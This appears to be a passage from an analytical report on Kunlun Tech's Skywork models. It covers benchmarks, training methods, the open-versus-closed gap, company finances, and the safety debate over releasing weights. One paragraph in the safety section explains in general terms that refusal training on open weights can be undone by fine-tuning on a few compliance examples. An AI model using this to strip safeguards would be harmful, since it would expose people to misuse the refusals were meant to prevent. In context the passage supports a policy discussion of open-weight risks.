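Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears twice because Kunlun's reports give conflicting results for it. It scores below R1V on both image tests in the R1V report but above R1V on both in the R1V2 report, although the version of Claude is the same. The R1V2 team used an OpenAI model to judge the answers, and different marking or instructions could easily shift a score by several points. On the 900-question version of MMMU that Kunlun used, R1V3 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by no more than one percentage point, or nine questions.

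Timing matters too. R1V matched the GPT-4o of May 2024, ten months after OpenAI released it.

### R1V2, R1V3 and Skywork-OR1

For R1V2, the team joined an InternVL vision encoder to QwQ-32B, Alibaba's open reasoning model. They dropped fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, which had made the model worse at maths. Instead they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, ranked by a Kunlun reward model, and then with GRPO. The model learns nothing from GRPO when all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. The share of useful examples fell from about 60% to under 40% during training. Storing useful examples and replaying them kept the share above 60%, but raised MMMU only from 73.4 to 73.6, or about two questions. The best version again changed only the connector, so R1V2's AIME score probably comes mostly from Alibaba's model.

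R1V3 started from InternVL-38B, a complete vision-language model. Kunlun first trained it to reason on about 12,000 examples generated by an early version of R1V2, some of them filtered with GPT-4o's help, after which it scored 68.1 on MMMU. Reinforcement learning on 15,000 maths problems raised the score to 74.5, although most MMMU questions are not about maths. Kunlun then trained only the connector, on 10,000 examples from 20 subjects, and the score rose to 76.0. Chris and colleagues had measured InternVL3-38B, probably the same starting model, at 70.1. If so, Kunlun's training as a whole raised the score by about six points.

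In 47 of R1V3's 900 MMMU answers, the reasoning includes a claim that the model can't see the image, even though it goes on to discuss what the image shows. R1V3 got 51% of those questions right, compared with 77% of the rest. The R1V3 team traced the problem to R1V2, whose language model had learned to reason without images.

The R1V3 comparison table leaves out o4-mini, which had scored 81.6 on MMMU in Kunlun's own report three months earlier. R1V3 also trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 16 points on EMMA, another test of reasoning about images. Kunlun had overtaken some closed models, but the best ones remained well ahead.

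Skywork-OR1, a text-only model that reasons about maths and code, is Kunlun's most convincing case of catching up. Skywork (2025) released its weights, training data and code on 13 April 2025. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in May, describes how the team took the same distilled DeepSeek model that R1V uses and trained the language model itself with a modified GRPO. They removed problems that the model always or never solved, because those give zero advantage in GRPO. They also kept the model from becoming too certain of its wording too early, since it would then stop trying alternatives and stop improving.

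The model's average score across two years of AIME and a programming test rose from 57.8 to 72.8. On the 2024 AIME it scored 82.2, beating DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model whose outputs had been used to train its starting point. Using open weights, a published method and problems whose answers a program can check, Skywork therefore surpassed a model it had built on, at least in maths. However, DeepSeek-R1 is also an open model, not a closed American one.

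### Whose openness helped

Kunlun clearly benefited from open models. R1V's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model built on Alibaba's Qwen. R1V2 took its language model from Alibaba and its encoder from InternVL, and R1V3 took nearly everything from InternVL. He and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with proving that simple rule-based rewards can improve reasoning. A company of Kunlun's size could hardly have paid to develop all of this itself.

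It is less clear how releasing R1V helped the model itself. Its scores would have been the same if Kunlun had kept the weights private, as it did with Skywork-o1 Lite and Preview. An outside developer might find a fault or improve the training method, and Kunlun could use that work in its next model. But in its reports, Kunlun doesn't credit any outside developer with improving a Skywork model.

The better defence is that followers as a group depend on somebody publishing, and if none of them did, they would soon have less to borrow. Skywork's OR1 team took the idea of lengthening the model's answers in stages from another team's project, DeepScaleR, and published its own recipe for others to use. Skywork called the release one of "the most transparent open-source practices in the industry". OR1 did come with data and code that DeepSeek had not published for R1. This gives Kunlun a reason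 to want openness in general, but any single company could catch up just as quickly by borrowing without publishing anything.

### Benchmarks and distillation

A company with a high benchmark score may still not be equal to the lab it is trying to catch. OpenAI had to discover that reasoning models worked, while Kunlun started after that was known. Benchmarks can also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't obtain. Training open models on the public questions, deliberately or not, would produce this difference.

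SemiAnalysis goes further and judges that DeepSeek-R1 did no economically valuable work, despite its scores. But it finds that more recent open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many coding and agent tasks. Open models may also be useful without catching up. Interconnects argues that they will always trail because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, but that the cost of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it. That is good for customers but less comforting for a developer that hopes to lead.

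Distillation raises a different doubt, because a model that learns from a stronger model's outputs depends on somebody building the stronger one first, and its progress partly reflects that earlier work. R1V depended on distillation twice, through DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o's corrections. When R1 came out, OpenAI in turn accused DeepSeek of using distillation as a short cut, but outsiders have not been able to settle whether it did.

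In an interview carried by DoNews, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compared catching up with closed labs to landing on the Moon. He said the first landing is the hardest, and once people know it can be done, others manage it even without the details. Lee listed distillation, reverse engineering and working from first principles as possible routes, and said that American companies studied DeepSeek too.

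Kunlun's experiments support Lee up to a point. The R1V3 team tried two kinds of further maths training on a model that had scored 68.1 on MMMU. Training it to imitate reasoning generated by the finished R1V3 lowered the score to 65.4, while reinforcement learning raised it to 74.5. Both methods improved its MathVista score. Imitation taught the model to do image-based maths and to sound thoughtful, but the improvement did not carry over to other subjects. So distillation gave Kunlun its starting points, and much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

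### The gap in late 2026

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. The gap on that index is eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI separately estimated the lag at three months and seven points. Lee puts the lag for Chinese models at about six months on average, ranging from three months when DeepSeek-R1 appeared to perhaps twelve later. The trailing models have kept pace as the best closed models improved, which is an achievement, but there is little sign that they are closing the gap.

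Individual releases can make the gap look smaller. When Moonshot, a Beijing startup, presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs a company that ranks AI models, thought open Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones. Moonshot's own benchmarks put K3 generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Another Fortune (2026) article reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored one point below GPT-5.6 Luna on an independent index. But Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu said at a Beijing summit that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed at all, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

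A lab that releases open weights still needs computing power to train its next model and to serve many customers. According to meeting minutes reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that resources were the biggest gap with the United States. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs could also pull ahead by training continuously on user feedback, most of which the makers of downloadable models never see.

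The leading open models of 2026, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, come from companies other than Kunlun. Kunlun therefore trails both the closed laboratories and the Chinese developers whose models it builds on.

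## Commercial return and the objections from business and safety

A company whose models trail both OpenAI's and Alibaba's will struggle to charge much for them. If Kunlun makes money from open release, it probably does so indirectly, by using free weights to attract developers, staff and attention, and earning revenue from apps, advertising, games and subscriptions. Fang is not on record making this argument. He said that being able to earn matters more than the amount, but we can infer from this only that he expected AI to pay for itself somehow.

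Kunlun has come closer to making it. In its annual report, 昆仑万维's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the company wrote that releasing Skywork o1 Open had lowered the technical barrier for the industry, attracted developers from around the world and advanced the commercial use of AI. It gave a more businesslike reason for opening SkyReels-V1, a video model for short dramas, which was to make AI dramas cheaper to produce and help that market grow. Kunlun owns an app that shows these dramas.

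Other Chinese developers seem to reason similarly. Tiezhen Wang, who used to work at Hugging Face, says in an aiproem interview, *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, that the makers of Qwen, Kimi and other models use openness to win attention, recruit staff and speed up research across the field. Kunlun certainly got some attention, counting nearly 700,000 downloads for its first two Skywork-Reward models and about 300,000 for the SkyReels series. An effect on hiring is harder to see. The company's research staff grew only from 1,508 to 1,554 in 2024, though the headcount doesn't show who joined.

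### Kunlun's accounts

The table gives Kunlun's results in billions of yuan. Underlying profit leaves out gains and losses that the company classes as one-off.

| Period | Revenue | Overseas share | R&D spending | Net profit | Underlying profit | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.92 | 86.0% | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2024 | 5.66 | 91.0% | 1.60 | −1.59 | −1.64 | 0.29 |
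| 2025 | 8.20 | 94.2% | – | −1.59 | −1.73 | −0.74 |
| January–September 2026 | 8.94 | – | – | 0.003 | −1.55 | – |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the 2024 annual report, and those for 2025 come from the summary of the 2025 annual report (昆仑万维, 2026). The 2026 figures come from *Kunlun Tech Co Q3 2026 earnings summary* (Quartr, 2026), a machine-generated summary from a financial data service.

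Increased spending on AI explains only part of Kunlun's move from profit to loss. Research expenses rose by about 575 million yuan in 2024, while the result worsened by 2.85 billion. Selling expenses rose by 684 million, and Kunlun also lost about 820 million on its investments, which had boosted the 2023 result. Even the underlying loss includes most of the investment losses, because Kunlun treats them as a normal part of its investment subsidiaries' business. The cash figures are a better guide because they exclude changes in share prices, and they also worsened steadily. For 2025, Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co (300418) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to research and sales costs.

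Kunlun's small profit in 2026 is not a recovery. The company earned 1.09 billion yuan in the first half, which Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co (300418) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) calls a turnaround, and lost almost exactly that much in the third quarter. The first-half profit came largely from an accounting gain on a subsidiary that Kunlun no longer controls. The subsidiary is almost certainly its AI chip developer. Outside investors and managers put 550 million yuan into the chip developer in April, which left Kunlun with a 48.6% stake.

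Very little of Kunlun's income has any visible connection to open models. In 2024, advertising, Opera's search business and overseas social networking brought in 80% of revenue. The business line closest to selling models, AI software technology, had revenue of 38.6 million yuan, or 0.68% of the total, and cost 43.8 million to provide. Even if free weights attracted every one of its customers, that line lost money before any research costs. The subsidiary that develops much of Kunlun's AI technology, Beijing Tiangong Zhili, had revenue of 17 million yuan that year and lost 586 million.

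AI income has since grown sharply, with the AI division earning 4.32 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, or 48% of revenue, according to Quartr. But most of this business is short dramas, and the company spent 5.82 billion yuan, or 65% of revenue, on marketing and other selling costs over the same period. Viewers don't care whether the model behind a drama is open-source, so Kunlun has to reach them through advertising.

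A model such as SkyReels may still help Kunlun make dramas more cheaply, but Kunlun would save just as much if it kept the weights private. Its drama production tool also uses video models from two rivals, ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling. Opera benefits from other companies' openness, since its users can run more than 150 models on their own computers, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

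In its 2024 report, Kunlun expected its AI model business to be profitable from 2027, after two years of fast growth and continued losses, so the losses so far are consistent with its plan. A profit in 2027 would be good evidence that the apps are commercially viable, but to attribute it to open release, Kunlun would also have to show that the releases brought in customers, improved its models or cut its costs.

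### Baidu's case for closed models

The business objection to open release is that training is expensive and each generation tends to cost more, while a rival that downloads the weights pays nothing towards training. The search company Baidu was China's best-known defender of closed models. Its founder, Robin Li, argued in April 2024 that closed models would stay ahead because they earn money to pay for computing power and staff. He also rejected the comparison with Linux, because programmers who use Linux can send back improvements to its code, but people who download a model rarely produce anything its maker can merge into the next version. Kunlun's experience supports him on that point, as its technical reports credit no outsider with improving a Skywork model.

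Baidu changed course in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and announced that it would open its next model family, Ernie 4.5. It published the weights on 30 June. Li now said that opening a strong model helps more people adopt it. Others had shared Baidu's earlier view. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, says that many in the industry had expected nearly all advanced AI models to be closed.

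Once DeepSeek was giving away a model about as good as Baidu's, Baidu could no longer charge much for its own, so it had less to lose by opening it. Its reversal therefore doesn't prove that open models are profitable, or show who will pay for the next one. Baidu at least sells cloud computing, so a developer who tries Ernie may end up renting Baidu's machines, but Kunlun reports no comparable business.

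An open model can also benefit its maker, according to Scientific American, because cloud companies can run it on their own machines for users the maker couldn't have served. This matters to Moonshot, which had to turn subscribers away from Kimi K3. It matters less to Kunlun, whose Skywork models have never had that problem. Users reached this way pay the cloud company, so the maker earns money from them only if the licence gives it a share.

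The business objection has little force for Kunlun's early releases. Skywork-13B was already behind Qwen-14B, and R1V consisted mostly of other developers' weights, so Kunlun gave up hardly any income by publishing them. The objection is much stronger for models that people would pay for, and Kunlun has mostly stopped giving those away.

### What Kunlun still opens

| Model | Introduced | Access |
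|---|---|---|
| Skywork-R1V4, reasons about images | November 2025 | closed |
| SkyReels-V3, video | November 2025 | open-weight since January 2026 |
| Mureka V8 and V9, music | January and March 2026 | Kunlun's app and developer interface |
| SkyReels-V4, video | February 2026 | Kunlun's developer interface |
| SkyClaw-v1.0, for AI agents | May 2026 | sold by price |
| Matrix-Game 3.5, world model | July 2026 | "core architecture" opened |

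Kunlun's project page for the R1V series describes R1V4 as closed, unlike the three earlier versions. But Kunlun's annual summary lists "the Skywork-R1V series" among the results it opened in 2025 without excepting R1V4, so an investor could easily assume that R1V4's weights are public. The summary also says that Kunlun has "fully opened" the API of SkyReels-V4, meaning that it accepts customers, whose programs can use the API to send requests to the model on Kunlun's machines.

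SkyReels is the clearest example of the change. Kunlun kept version 3 private for about two months, published it in January 2026 and introduced version 4 in February. At its launch, version 4 ranked first for video with sound on the comparison site Artificial Analysis, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2. In the summary, Kunlun presents this as a leap from leading in open-source technology to leading the world in performance. That is the closest Kunlun comes to giving a reason for keeping version 4's weights private, though it doesn't really explain the decision.

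The pattern of releases does suggest a commercial reason for keeping some models closed. Kunlun sells video and music tools and now keeps its best video and music models closed, although music was among the model families that Fang announced as open in 2022. It continues to publish its world models, for which it has no comparable product yet because it is still testing its AI game. A company that sells the newest version of a model and gives away the previous one gets some attention from developers at little cost. R1V4 fits this pattern less well, because Kunlun compared it mainly with Google's Gemini 2.5 models and did not claim that it led the world.

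SkyClaw shows that a closed product can be built on open-source software. Kunlun had introduced an agent called SkyClaw, a program that carries out tasks for its user, in February, and built it by reworking the open-source project OpenClaw. Kunlun therefore still uses open-source work but releases less of its own. Alex He argues in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source* that China's embrace of open AI is real but depends on conditions that may not last. At Kunlun, one such condition seems to have been the lack of a model good enough to sell.

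### Weights that nobody can recall

The safety objection starts with the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The operator of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account or correct a fault for every user at once. After someone downloads the weights of an open model, the developer can't see what they do with them, and deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies.

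Safeguards are also fairly easy to remove. Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune it again on examples of compliance, and a small set is often enough, because the refusal training suppressed the model's abilities without erasing them. A base model such as Skywork-13B has even fewer safeguards to remove, since its makers had not yet trained it to refuse anything.

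Defenders of open release reply that outsiders can inspect an open model more thoroughly. Kunlun, for example, could test Qwen-14B and Aquila2-34B for leaked exam questions because their makers had published the weights. People who run a model themselves also keep control over their data and don't depend on the developer's later decisions. Kunlun mentions privacy as one reason Opera supports models on users' own computers.

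But the most important reply for Kunlun is that releasing another model makes little difference if a criminal can already download an equally capable one. By this standard, Skywork-13B added very little, since the stronger Qwen-14B was already available. R1V added little for text tasks because it used DeepSeek's language model. Its ability to work from images was a modest addition.

This defence gets weaker when every developer relies on it. Each can point to the models that others have released, and the models anyone can download keep getting more capable, even though no single release adds much. By late November 2026 Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open-source model in the world.

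It is also hard to reconcile with claims to be first or best. SkyReels-A1, which Kunlun open-sourced in 2025, transfers facial expressions and movements to the person in a picture, and SkyReels-V3 can animate a figure to match an audio recording. Both could help someone fake a video of a real person. Kunlun says that version 3 led the industry in animating figures from sound. If so, its release gave impersonators a better tool than any they could download before. By this measure, the video models deserve more scrutiny than Skywork-13B or R1V, though they have had less attention in arguments about open language models.

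### The precautions Kunlun took

Kunlun has withdrawn at least one of its open releases. It published SkyPile, its collection of Chinese web text, on 30 October 2023. On 7 December, Skywork announced in a single line that the collection was open again after a safety review, without saying what prompted the review, who carried it out or what changed. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so the concern could have been personal data, politically forbidden text or something else. Kunlun warns that SkyPile may still contain email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and asks users to filter it further. If the review removed anything, that material is still in any copies people downloaded before the withdrawal.

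Kunlun's broad conditions for Skywork-13B forbid using the model to threaten national or social security or to break the law, and forbid offering it in an internet service without a security review and official registration. Kunlun accepts no responsibility for misuse, data leaks or "public opinion risks". A company with lawyers will probably respect these terms, but Kunlun cannot tell when an anonymous user ignores them. The registration rule works better because it applies to services, which the authorities can find, although China's internet regulator never learns of someone who runs the model at home for a private purpose. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, according to Kunlun.

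A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because teaching the model to comply doesn't give it knowledge it never acquired. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could still train that knowledge in. Skywork reports filtering harmful and sensitive text out of the training data for Skywork-13B, but it published no scores comparing the model with and without the filter, so outsiders can't tell whether the filtering made the model less useful to an attacker.

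Kunlun does not seem to have tested how dangerous the models were before it released them. Its published evaluations of Skywork-13B cover exams, mathematics, predicting Chinese text and the effect of compression. The R1V report likewise covers reasoning and includes no safety tests. Testing whether a base model refuses requests would have made little sense, but Kunlun could have checked whether either model gave useful help with, say, a cyberattack. The check would very likely have shown that Skywork-13B could give little such help.

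Fang is not known to have commented publicly on the misuse of released weights. As Kunlun's legal representative, he vouched for the accuracy of the accounts in its 2024 annual report, which opens with thirteen risk warnings. The warnings about AI cover failed investments, stronger competitors, staff shortages and reputational damage from ethical or legal disputes. None of them covers what third parties might do with a model Kunlun has released.
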